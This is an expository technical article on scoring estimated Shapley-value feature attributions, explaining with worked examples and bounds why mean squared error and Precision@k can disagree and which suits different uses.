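# Precision@k and mean squared error as criteria for judging feature attributions, and where they disagree

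## Feature attributions and the two ways of scoring them

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, giving each input a score for its part in the output. The inputs, or features, may be columns of a table, patches of an image or words of a text. People use attributions to explain single decisions and to find out where a model goes wrong. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. For most models they take too long to compute exactly, so software estimates them, and anyone who compares two estimation methods needs a way to grade their estimates.

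Estimated feature attributions are commonly scored in two ways. Mean squared error (MSE) measures how far the estimated values are from the correct ones, and precision@k measures how many of the k most important features the estimate gets right. The two scores often agree, as expected, since accurate values should produce an accurate ranking. But they can also rank the same methods differently, and understanding why requires knowing what Shapley values are and how estimators approximate them.

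### One prediction and its game

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from three features: floor area (feature 1), district (feature 2) and whether there is a balcony (feature 3). For one flat, it predicts a price 90,000 euros higher than it would with no information about the flat. An attribution has to divide those 90,000 euros among the three features.

That requires knowing what the model outputs when it has only some of the features to go on. A coalition is a subset of the features that stays visible while the rest drop out. The game, written v, is the function that gives the model's output for every coalition. In tens of thousands of euros, let the game be:

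- v(none) = 0
- v(1) = 4, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 0
- v(12) = 8, v(13) = 4, v(23) = 2
- v(123) = 9

Floor area alone is worth 4 and the district alone 2, but together they are worth 8, which is 2 more than their sum. The balcony adds 1 when both other features are present and nothing otherwise.

A model that expects three inputs will not run on two, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value. There are three common rules for doing this. The first inserts a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average value. The marginal rule draws replacement values from the data, regardless of which features remain visible, and averages the model's output over the draws. The conditional rule draws only values that fit the visible features: if the district is known and the floor area is not, it averages the output over floor areas that occur in that district. This avoids the unrealistic flats that the marginal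 rule can produce, but it requires estimating the conditional distributions, which is hard.

This choice can change the scores considerably. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, although the model and its prediction are the same. Marginal and conditional removal also give the same game only when the features are independent of one another. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), SHAP, the framework that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, was first defined with the conditional rule, but its general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, uses the marginal rule by default. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) combines removal rules with different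 model behaviours and ways of summarising the results, and arrives at 80 methods, 68 of them new.

So two attributions can differ because they measure different things, even when neither has any estimation error. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. MSE and Precision@k, as used for judging estimators, apply after the game has been chosen. They compare an estimate with the reference values, which are the exact or nearly exact attributions for that same game.

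### The Shapley value

Add the features one at a time, in some order, and record how much the output changes as each one joins. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders. Three features have six orders:

| Order of joining | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
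| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 16/3 | 10/3 | 1/3 |

Floor area gets about 53,000 euros, the district about 33,000 and the balcony about 3,000. For d features the same average, with equal coalitions grouped together, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order.

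We can get the same result more quickly by breaking the game into 4 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2, a bonus of 2 when features 1 and 2 are both present, and a bonus of 1 when all three features are present. The Shapley value splits each bonus equally among the features that produce it, so feature 1 gets 4 + 1 + 1/3 = 16/3.

The three scores add up to 9, the output with all features minus the output with none. This property is called efficiency, and it holds in every row of the table as well as in the average. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule for dividing the total satisfies efficiency and three other conditions: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and when two games are added, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two games.

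### The same values as a regression

Shapley values have a second definition that looks nothing like the first, and it matters more for what follows. Try to imitate the game with a simple additive rule, in which each feature has one fixed score and the predicted output of a coalition is the sum of its members' scores. No additive rule can reproduce the flat example exactly, because of the bonuses. The Shapley values are the scores that come closest, in a weighted least-squares sense, among all those that add up to the right total. With v(none) = 0:

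$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=v(\text{all}),$$

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

Papers write the weights in several forms, some with an extra d − 1 in the numerator, but these differ only by a constant factor, which does not change where the minimum is. The result goes back to Charnes and colleagues (1988). *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes it geometrically, with the Shapley values as the projection of the game onto the additive functions that satisfy efficiency.

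The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. With three features every weight is 1/6, so the flat example is an ordinary least-squares problem over six coalitions, and its answer can be checked by hand. The additive rule's errors (actual output minus predicted) are −4/3, −4/3 and −1/3 for the single features, −2/3 for features 1 and 2 together, and −5/3 for each of the other two pairs. When the attributions must add up to a fixed total, the squared error is at its minimum only if the errors over the coalitions containing a given feature have the same sum for every feature. Here that sum is −11/3 for all three features.

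### Estimating from a limited budget

Both definitions need the output for all 2^d coalitions, which is eight for the flat, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Under the marginal rule, each output is an average over many runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that makes exact computation fast for arbitrary models is unlikely. Some types of model have shortcuts. For example, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees in polynomial time, which is one reason benchmarks can have reference values for games with many features.

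Other cases require an estimator, an algorithm that works from a limited number of coalitions, called its budget. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024) argue in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* that the budget should count single evaluations of the game, because running the model usually takes most of the time and because counting pairs of evaluations would put methods that don't use pairs at a disadvantage.

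Permutation sampling follows the first definition. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits it to Castro and colleagues in 2009. The algorithm adds the features in a random order, records how much each one changes the output when it joins, and averages these changes over many such orders. A single order gives an estimate for every feature. For example, the order 2, 3, 1 gives the flat the scores 7, 2 and 0. The scores from one order have the correct sum because the intermediate outputs cancel, a telescoping argument that *Shapley Values* (2025) uses in a proof about groups of features that do not interact. The estimates are right on average, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. The weakness is that each evaluation of the game helps estimate the scores of at most two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next.

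KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the regression to estimate Shapley values. It samples coalitions, runs the model on them, and solves the least-squares problem on the sample alone, with the sum of the scores still fixed. The fitted coefficients are the estimates. Suppose that for the flat it draws only {1} and {2}. Scores of 4 and 2 fit these two outputs perfectly, and efficiency then leaves 3 for the balcony, nine times its true value. If the sample also contains {1, 2}, the fit gives 14/3, 8/3 and 5/3, which is much closer. With all six coalitions, it gives the exact values.

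In its basic form, KernelSHAP draws each coalition with probability proportional to its weight in the regression. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this heuristic and propose drawing every coalition size equally often, with a correction in the weights. Practical versions also draw each coalition together with its complement and avoid drawing the same coalition twice. Avoiding repeats matters for small games, where repeated draws can leave an error even after 2^d evaluations.

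Each coalition in KernelSHAP's regression affects all the scores at once, so KernelSHAP generally uses a budget more efficiently than permutation sampling does. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) also reports this advantage, and adds that KernelSHAP converges to the right values but that it is not known whether it is unbiased at a finite budget. This seems to matter little in practice, since Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the bias as negligible in *SIM-Shapley*.

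### Grading an estimate

Write $\hat\phi_i$ for the estimated score of feature i and $\phi_i$ for its reference value. The mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2.$$

Estimators are random, so benchmarks usually also average the squared error over repeated runs or many predictions. Kolpaczki and colleagues define the MSE for one feature at a time, as the expected squared error over the estimator's random draws. This form equals variance plus squared bias, which makes it convenient to analyse. MSE is also the field's usual measure. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, for example, ranks eleven estimators on eight games by average MSE in its main results table.

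Precision@k discards the numbers and keeps two lists, the k features with the highest estimated scores and the k features with the highest reference values. It is the share of the first list that also appears in the second:

$$\text{Precision@}k=\frac{|\,\text{top }k\text{ by estimate}\;\cap\;\text{top }k\text{ by reference}\,|}{k}.$$

Permutation sampling gets the estimate 7, 2, 0 from the single order 2, 3, 1. The errors are 5/3, −4/3 and −1/3, so the MSE is (25/9 + 16/9 + 1/9)/3 = 14/9, or about 1.56. A typical error is the square root of that, roughly 12,500 euros. Floor area has both the highest estimated score and the highest reference value, so Precision@1 is 1.

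If the algorithm had drawn the order 1, 3, 2 instead, the estimate would have been 4, 5, 0. The errors would then be −4/3, 5/3 and −1/3, which are the same three numbers as before with the first two swapped, so the MSE is again 14/9. But this estimate puts the district first, so its Precision@1 is 0. (Precision@2 is 1 for both estimates, since both have floor area and district as the top two.) Only the first estimate correctly identifies the main reason for the price, even though both have the same MSE. Precision@k, however, ignores the scale of the scores. It stays the same if every score is multiplied by ten, which would turn the flat's extra 90,000 euros into 900,000.

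### Two squared errors, and no ranking in either

KernelSHAP is a least-squares method that minimises a misfit over coalitions, the weighted squared difference between the game's outputs and the sums of scores. It does not minimise the MSE, which is the average over features of the squared difference between estimated and reference attributions. An estimator can compute the misfit on its own sample, but computing the MSE requires the reference values.

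MSE and misfit can disagree. The exact Shapley values of the flat have an MSE of zero by definition, but their misfit over the six coalitions is 29/18, about 1.61, because no additive rule can reproduce the bonuses. The scores 4, 2 and 3 that KernelSHAP found from {1} and {2} had no misfit on that sample, but their MSE is 32/9, about 3.56.

Over the full set of coalitions, however, there is an exact link. A step in Musco and Witter's proofs shows that for any estimate that satisfies efficiency, with the weights w(s) given above,

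$$\text{misfit of the estimate}=\text{misfit of the Shapley values}+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2.$$

The last term is the MSE. For the estimate 7, 2, 0, the sum is 29/18 + 14/9 = 19/6, which matches the total of the six weighted squared misses computed directly. The first term on the right depends only on the game, so any change to the estimate that lowers the full misfit lowers the MSE by the same amount. A regression on a good sample of coalitions therefore tends to do well on MSE, even without access to the reference values.

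Musco and Witter use this link to bound the squared error of the attributions. Their version of KernelSHAP brings the misfit, with high probability, to within a chosen factor of its minimum, using a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The bound on squared error is looser for games that an additive rule fits badly. There is no corresponding bound on ranking mistakes, and deriving one would require knowing how far apart the reference values are. For example, the estimates 4, 5, 0 and 7, 2, 0 rank the first two features differently, but both have a misfit of 19/6, so they score equally on the full regression objective.

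In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) extend KernelSHAP by adding products of features to the regression, so that it can represent bonuses like those in the flat example. They evaluated the method by MSE and Precision@5, among other measures, and report in an appendix that the advantage of the extra terms is less clear-cut on Precision@5, "since ranking is not considered in the optimization objective". The same is true of KernelSHAP. Every term in the objective compares an output of the game with a sum of scores, and no term depends on which of two features has the higher score. An error that swaps the first and second features therefore adds no more to the objective than an error of the same size that leaves them in order.

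## Why a smaller squared error can come with a worse list of top features

In the flat example, two estimates had the same MSE, but only one ranked the correct feature first. A method can even have a much smaller MSE than another and still give a worse list of top features, as the six-feature example below shows. The reference values and both sets of estimates each add up to 1, so both methods satisfy efficiency.

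| Feature | Reference | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.295 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 6 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| MSE | | 0.000075 | 0.0098 |
| Precision@2 | | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision@3 | | 1 | 1 |

Method A gets four of the six features exactly right and misses the other two by 0.015 each. Its squared errors add up to 0.00045, so its MSE is 0.000075. Method B misses all six features, with errors of 0.20, 0.05, −0.08, −0.07, −0.05 and −0.05. Its squared errors add up to 0.0588, so its MSE is about 131 times that of A. But B ranks features 1 and 2 highest, as the reference does, while A ranks feature 3 just ahead of feature 2 and so gets only one of the top two right.

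At k = 3 the methods tie, because both have features 1, 2 and 3 on top and Precision@k ignores the order within the list. The result differs at k = 2 because of the gap at k, which is the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest reference values. The gap is 0.02 at k = 2 and 0.26 at k = 3. A's two errors have opposite signs and together bring the values 0.03 closer, which is enough to reverse a gap of 0.02 but far too small to reverse one of 0.26.

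B's errors are also larger than the 0.02 gap at k = 2, but they don't change the top two features, because B raises feature 2 and lowers feature 3, which widens the gap to 0.15. More than two thirds of B's squared error comes from feature 1, which already ranked first and whose lead B increases.

The direction of the errors affects Precision@k, but squaring removes it from the MSE. Reversing the sign of every error in B gives the estimate (0.30, 0.25, 0.36, 0.09, 0.05, −0.05), which still adds up to 1 and still has an MSE of 0.0098. Feature 3 now leads, feature 2 drops out of the top two, and Precision@2 falls from 1 to 0.5.

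### How small an error guarantees the right list

A small enough MSE does guarantee a correct list, and how small it must be depends on the gap. A feature can drop out of the top k only if another takes its place. Call the first feature displaced and the second an intruder. There are equally many of each, so we can pair each displaced feature i with a different intruder j.

Write $e_i=\hat\phi_i-\phi_i$ for the error of feature i and g for the gap at k. In the reference, i is in the top k and j is not, so $\phi_i-\phi_j\ge g$. In the estimate, j ranks at least as high as i, so $\hat\phi_j\ge\hat\phi_i$. Together these give

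$$e_j-e_i=(\hat\phi_j-\hat\phi_i)+(\phi_i-\phi_j)\ \ge\ g.$$

The two errors have to cover the gap between them. They do so with the least squared error when they split it evenly, with feature i too low by g/2 and feature j too high by g/2. The squared errors of the pair therefore add up to at least g²/2. If the list contains m intruders, the m pairs have no feature in common, and the total squared error, d · MSE, is at least m · g²/2. Since 1 − Precision@k equals m/k,

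$$1-\text{Precision@}k\ \le\ \frac{2d\cdot\text{MSE}}{k\,g^2}.$$

An MSE below g²/(2d) guarantees a perfect list, because the number of intruders must then be less than one, and therefore zero. The bound and the actual number of intruders for the two methods compare as follows.

| k | Gap | Intruders in A: bound | Intruders in A: actual | Intruders in B: bound | Intruders in B: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
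| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 1 | 294 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |

For A, the bound proves that the lists at k = 1 and k = 3 are correct. At k = 2 it gives 1 − Precision@2 ≤ 1.125, which is true of any estimate. For B, the bound at k = 3 proves only that at most one listed feature is wrong, and at k = 2 it rules out nothing, although both lists are correct.

This bound cannot be improved for a single mistake. An estimate that puts features 2 and 3 at 0.29 each has an MSE of 0.000033, exactly g²/(2d), and breaking the tie the wrong way halves its Precision@2. The bound is loose for most estimates because it covers the worst case, where all of the squared error is on the features next to the border. If A's squared error were spread evenly over the six features, each would be off by about 0.0087. Two errors of that size can narrow the gap between two features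 by at most 0.0173, which is less than g, so the top two would be correct at the same MSE.

A condition on the largest error avoids this weakness: if every feature is off by less than half the gap, the top-k list is exact. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use this condition in a system that picks out the most useful sentences of a long text, by their Shapley values, before a language model reads it. They derive how many random orders permutation sampling needs for the right top-k list. If the game's outputs lie between 0 and R and the list may be wrong with probability at most δ, then

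$$M\ \ge\ \frac{8R^2\ln(2d/\delta)}{g^2}$$

orders are enough. With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the six-feature example needs about 650 orders at k = 3 and about 110,000 at k = 2. Nobody would sample that many orders for a game with 64 coalitions, and worst-case formulas like this one usually ask for more than necessary. The ratio is the useful part: a gap 13 times narrower takes 169 times as many orders. In their system the game is itself a neural network's approximation of the true one, which makes things harder. If its outputs may be off by ε, the guarantee requires a gap wider than 4ε, however many orders the estimator samples.

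### What a wrong list costs

A narrow gap between reference values makes mistakes likely, but it also limits how much value they lose. In the example, the reference values of the top two features add up to 0.80, and those of A's top two add up to 0.78. A's mistake loses 0.02, or 2.5 percent of the highest possible total.

There is a bound for this loss too, and it comes from research on web search. Cossock and Zhang, in *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking* (published in 2008, after a conference version in 2006), asked how well a search engine ranks pages if it sorts them by a regression's predictions of their relevance. They grade a ranking by discounted cumulated gain, which adds up the relevance of the listed pages with more weight on the higher places. If we give the first k places weight 1 and the rest weight 0, this is the total reference value of the top-k list, and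 their theorem becomes

$$\text{value lost}\ \le\ \sqrt{2k\,d\cdot\text{MSE}}.$$

Pairing each displaced feature $i$ with an intruder $j$ gives the same result. Each swap loses $\phi_i-\phi_j$, which is at most $e_j-e_i$. Summing these losses and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound on the squared errors.

At k = 2, the bound is 0.042 for A, whose actual loss is 0.02, and 0.485 for B, whose actual loss is zero. The bound does not depend on the gap between the reference values, so a small MSE guarantees a list with nearly the right total value even when those values are too close for it to guarantee the right features. Precision@k counts A's near miss as a full mistake, just as if A had listed feature 6. The inclusion-exclusion error is an alternative that accounts for the size of the miss.

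Every swap loses at least g, so dividing the value bound by k · g also gives a limit on 1 − Precision@k. This limit is the square root of the gap bound, so it is the weaker of the two whenever they are below 1.

### A perfect list at any MSE

Although a wrong list at a given gap guarantees a minimum MSE, a correct list doesn't limit how large the MSE can be. For example, multiplying all six reference values by 10 preserves their order, so Precision@k is 1 for every k, but the MSE is 5.8. In general, multiplying by c gives an MSE of (c − 1)² times the average squared reference value, which grows without limit as c increases.

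A perfect ranking can still have a large MSE when efficiency requires the scores to add up to 1. The six scores then average 1/6, and stretching them around that average instead of around zero keeps their sum at 1. Doubling each score's distance from 1/6 gives (0.833, 0.433, 0.393, −0.127, −0.167, −0.367). These scores rank the features perfectly, but their MSE is 0.044, more than four times B's. Stretching the distances tenfold raises the MSE to 3.5.

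The distortion can also be non-uniform. Cossock and Zhang mention a training objective whose ideal solution is the cube root of the expected relevance, and point out that this leaves the ranking unchanged. Taking cube roots would change the reference value of feature 1 from 0.50 to 0.79 and that of feature 4 from 0.02 to 0.27. Every top-k list would still be correct, but feature 4 would seem to contribute a third as much as feature 1, when it actually contributes one twenty-fifth as much.

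### Errors that all features share

A ranking depends only on the differences between scores. If an estimate gets feature 2 and feature 3 wrong by the same amount in the same direction, their order is safe. It therefore makes sense to measure the error of the differences directly. For features i and j this error is $e_i-e_j$, and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs. Expanding the squares and adding them up gives

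$$\sum_{i<j}(e_i-e_j)^2=d\sum_i e_i^2-\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2.$$

With $\bar e$ for the mean error, division by the number of pairs gives

$$\text{average squared error of the differences}=\frac{2d}{d-1}\,\big(\text{MSE}-\bar e^{\,2}\big).$$

MSE is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors across features. The mean error shifts every feature's score by the same amount, so only the variance part can change the order of the scores.

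For example, adding 0.10 to every reference value gives (0.60, 0.40, 0.38, 0.12, 0.10, 0.00). The MSE is 0.01, slightly worse than B's. The mean error is 0.10 and its square is also 0.01, so the right-hand side is zero. The differences between features therefore all match the reference, and so does the whole ranking. This holds only for rankings by signed score. Many people rank features by absolute score, so that strong negative effects also count as important, and a shared error can change that ranking. Feature 6 has the fourth-largest absolute value in the reference, but after the shift its score is 0.00 and it comes last, so Precision@4 by absolute value drops to 0.75.

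One source of shared errors is the game itself. In the Shapley formula, v(none) enters every feature's score with weight −1/d and v(all) with weight 1/d, so an error in the model's output without any features shifts every score by the same amount. For the flat, setting v(none) 30,000 euros too high would lower each of the three scores by 10,000 euros without changing their order. Setting any other coalition's output too high raises the scores of its members and lowers the others, and these changes cancel in the sum. Sampling can also make errors move together, and correlated sampling does so on purpose to make the differences between scores more precise.

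### What enforcing efficiency changes

An estimator can find out its own mean error without seeing a single reference value. The reference values must add up to v(all) − v(none), which takes two evaluations, so

$$\bar e=\frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_i\hat\phi_i-\big[v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})\big]\Big).$$

Subtracting this amount from every score enforces efficiency. By the identity above, it also lowers the MSE by $\bar e^{\,2}$. It does not change any signed top-k list, so Precision@k stays the same at every k. If a benchmark compares a method with and without this correction, the corrected version's lower MSE does not show that it is better at finding the important features.

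When all the methods in a comparison satisfy efficiency, each method's errors average to zero across features, so shared error doesn't contribute to the disagreement between MSE and precision@k. The mean squared error of the pairwise differences between attributions is then a fixed multiple of the MSE. With six features the multiple is 2.4, which gives 0.00018 for A and 0.0235 for B, so A also estimates differences far better on average. But A's largest error in any of the 15 differences is 0.03, and it occurs in the difference between features 2 and 3, the one pair that determines the top two.

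KernelSHAP instead keeps the total fixed during the regression. In Fumagalli and colleagues' implementation, when there are no interaction terms, as in KernelSHAP, every feature starts with an equal share of the total. The regression then fits only the departures from that share, which must sum to zero. These departures depend on the sampled coalitions, so the constraint can affect some features much more than others.

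The flat, with only {1} and {2} in the sample, shows how far this can go. The sample holds no information about the balcony. Suppose that a fit without the efficiency condition leaves the balcony at zero:

| Fit to {1} and {2} | Floor area | District | Balcony | MSE | Precision@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No efficiency condition | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Equal shift afterwards | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |
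| Condition inside the regression | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.56 | 0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 5.33 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The scores from the first fit add up to 6 instead of 9. An equal shift adds 1 to each feature's score and removes most of the error. The regression that requires the scores to add up to 9 adds all of the missing 3 to the balcony's score, which then exceeds the district's, and both precision@k and mean squared error get worse. A sample of two coalitions is an extreme case, and with more data the requirement usually helps. But unlike an equal shift, it can change the list of top features, for better or worse.

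Some training methods drop the shared error from the objective. Cossock and Zhang describe a regression that gives each search query a free constant, chosen to minimise the squared error. The best constant cancels the mean error, which leaves d times the bracket in the identity to be minimised. Chen and colleagues use no target values, because computing exact ones would take too many calls to a language model. They instead use human annotations of which sentences support the answer to a question, and penalise the network whenever the Shapley value of a supporting sentence is less than 0.15 above that of an irrelevant one. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change this objective, and there is no reason to expect a model trained this way to have a low MSE.

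### Shrinkage and sparse fits

Noisy estimates tend to be too spread out, because noise pushes some scores up and others down. Statisticians often correct for this by shrinking, which means moving every estimate some way towards a common value. Take B and move each score 30 percent of the way towards the average of 1/6:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 | MSE |
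|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.0098 |
| B after shrinking | 0.54 | 0.295 | 0.19 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.055 | 0.0020 |

The MSE falls by four fifths. The order of the scores is the same as before, and so is Precision@k at every k.

Here the choice of 30 percent relied on the reference values, which an estimator doesn't have. But some shrinkage helps in general. Suppose that an estimator satisfies efficiency and is right on average, with an expected MSE of σ², and let s² be the variance of the reference values across features. If we keep a fraction λ of each score's distance from the average, the expected MSE becomes

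$$\lambda^2\sigma^2+(1-\lambda)^2s^2.$$

The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the bias that shrinking introduces. The minimum is at λ = s²/(s² + σ²), which is below 1 for any estimator with noise. When the noise is as large as the variance of the reference values, the best λ is one half, which halves the expected MSE. Adding this step to an existing estimator can greatly reduce its MSE without changing its lists of top features.

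Shrinking all the scores by the same factor preserves their order, but shrinking uncertain scores more than precise ones can change it. If a method shrinks feature 2's score from 0.30 to 0.24 and leaves feature 3's at 0.28, feature 2 drops out of the top two. A penalty on large coefficients in the regression can also reorder the scores, since the sampled coalitions rarely provide equal information about every feature.

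Sparse fitting sets small scores to exactly zero and keeps the larger ones. It suits games where most features do almost nothing. Setting features 4 and 5 to zero in the reference example costs an MSE of only 0.000067, less than A's, and leaves the top three intact. A fit that keeps just two features has more trouble:

- If it keeps features 1 and 2 at their correct values, the MSE is 0.0148 and Precision@2 is 1.
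- If it keeps features 1 and 3 at their correct values, the MSE is 0.0167 and Precision@2 is 0.5.

Choosing the wrong feature raises MSE by 13 percent and halves Precision@2. With few sampled coalitions, the choice between two features this close depends largely on chance.

Ties are another problem. In the fit that keeps features 1 and 2, the other four all score zero, so a tie-breaking rule must choose which of them ranks third. A random choice picks feature 3 one time in four, so the average Precision@3 is 0.75, even though the fit contains no information about third place. For a sparse method, Precision@k stops being informative once k exceeds the number of features with a positive score.

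### The same disagreement in search and recommendation

Researchers working on search engines and recommender systems ran into this problem years before anyone benchmarked Shapley estimators. These systems predict a number for each item and then show the user a short list.

The value bound of Cossock and Zhang supports regression, since the ranking approaches the best possible one as squared error goes to zero. They add that such a small error is generally not necessary, and that some errors matter more than others. Their example has three items with true values 1, 1 and 0, and a grade that gives weight 2 to first place and weight 1 to second. An error in the third item can lower the grade twice as much as an equal error in either of the others, because it can put the third item above both, but MSE weights all three errors equally.

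For long lists, Cossock and Zhang prove a more refined bound. A system has to estimate the top items accurately, but for the rest it only needs to avoid overestimating them so badly that they enter the top. In the six-feature example, B gives feature 4 a score of −0.05 instead of 0.02. At k = 3 this underestimate doesn't matter, and a larger one wouldn't either. An overestimate would matter only once it raised feature 4's score to 0.20, B's score for feature 3. Cossock and Zhang turned the bound into a training method that puts more weight on the important items and penalises low-ranked ones only for scores that are too high. Yahoo, where both worked, used a variant in its search engine, and they report that it ranked pages substantially better as a result.

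*Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin, 2010) tested how well a range of algorithms pick a few items that a user will like, and found that improvements in the root mean squared error (RMSE) of predicted ratings often did not improve the lists. RMSE, the usual measure at the time, orders methods exactly as MSE does. A naive algorithm that gives every user the same recommendations did better than some common personalised methods and came close to the sophisticated ones. PureSVD, one of the strong performers, treats every missing rating as a zero. This pulls its predictions far below the ratings people actually give, so they are poor estimates of ratings, but they still put the items in a good order.

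These findings do not contradict the bound, because the two metrics in the recommender tests cover different items. People rate only a small, non-random fraction of the available items. RMSE is computed on that fraction, but recommendations are chosen from all the items. The bound applies only when the squared error is small across every item that could be recommended. A model can predict the rated items very well and still put an unrated item that the user would dislike at the top of the list.

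This difference in coverage seems to explain a good part of the result. *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random (2010)* shows that a missing rating is informative, and that methods can use this information to put more of the right items in the top k. Steck and Xin, in *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*, cite large gains from accounting for missing ratings, compared with leading methods that minimise RMSE on the observed ones. Those methods minimised squared error over the wrong set of items, and might have done much better by minimising it over the full set.

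Unlike the recommender tests, benchmarks of attribution methods have a reference value for every feature, so MSE and Precision@k both cover all d features. The recommender tests are good evidence that researchers can spend years reducing squared error without improving their top-k lists, but they probably overstate how often the two metrics will disagree about attributions.

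## Choosing the criterion by how the explanation will be used

When MSE and Precision@k disagree, the one to trust depends on how the explanation will be used. Some users act on which features rank highest, such as a lender telling an applicant why it refused a loan, or a biologist picking a few genes to study next. Others act on the size of the scores, such as an auditor asking how much an applicant's age contributed to a refusal.

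In the six-feature example, method B is better for a lender that has to give two reasons, because its top two features are the correct ones. The auditor is better served by method A, whichever feature the auditor asks about, because every one of its scores is closer to the reference value than method B's.

### The case for ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, argue that the exact value of a score may matter less in practice than its rank. Their example is a scientist who predicts disease risk from genetic profiles and then studies the genes with the highest scores. They add that explanations often show only a few features to avoid overwhelming the reader. For this reason, LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs around it, can use a fixed number of features. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore designed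 statistical tests of whether a top-k list is correct.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked people who use attributions at work. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always explain a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Asked what counts as a disagreement, they talked about rank and direction:

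- 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically look at the top five to ten.
- 19 look at the sign of a feature's contribution.
- 18 look at the order among the top features.
- 16 look at the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

Hardly anyone judged disagreement by the values themselves. Of the 25, 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP gives Shapley values. That is a good reason not to compute a squared error between LIME and SHAP explanations, but it does not apply to an estimated Shapley value and its reference value, which measure the same quantity in the same units.

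The interviewees also care about differences that Precision@k can't measure. Krishna and colleagues define a measure called feature agreement, which is Precision@k with features ranked by absolute score and a second explanation in place of the reference. It ignores order within the top k, so method A's swap of features 2 and 3 doesn't lower the score at k = 3, though 18 of the interviewees would call the swap a disagreement. When the ranking uses absolute scores, even an estimate that matches the reference except for having every sign reversed gets a perfect Precision@k.

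Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to care about which factors an explanation names. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant they have a right to receive them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders need not give any particular number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. But they must not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

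The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* dates the amended commentary to July 21. The summary of the changes in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, but does not mention the reasons for refusals.

Precision@4 comes close to measuring whether a short list of feature names without numbers is correct. But only features that lowered the applicant's score can be reasons for a refusal, so the ranking should start from the most negative attribution rather than the largest absolute value. The sizes of the attributions also matter, because the lender has to decide how many reasons are principal. If one factor explains almost the whole refusal, a list of four may be correct by Precision@4 and still include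 three reasons that hardly affected the decision.

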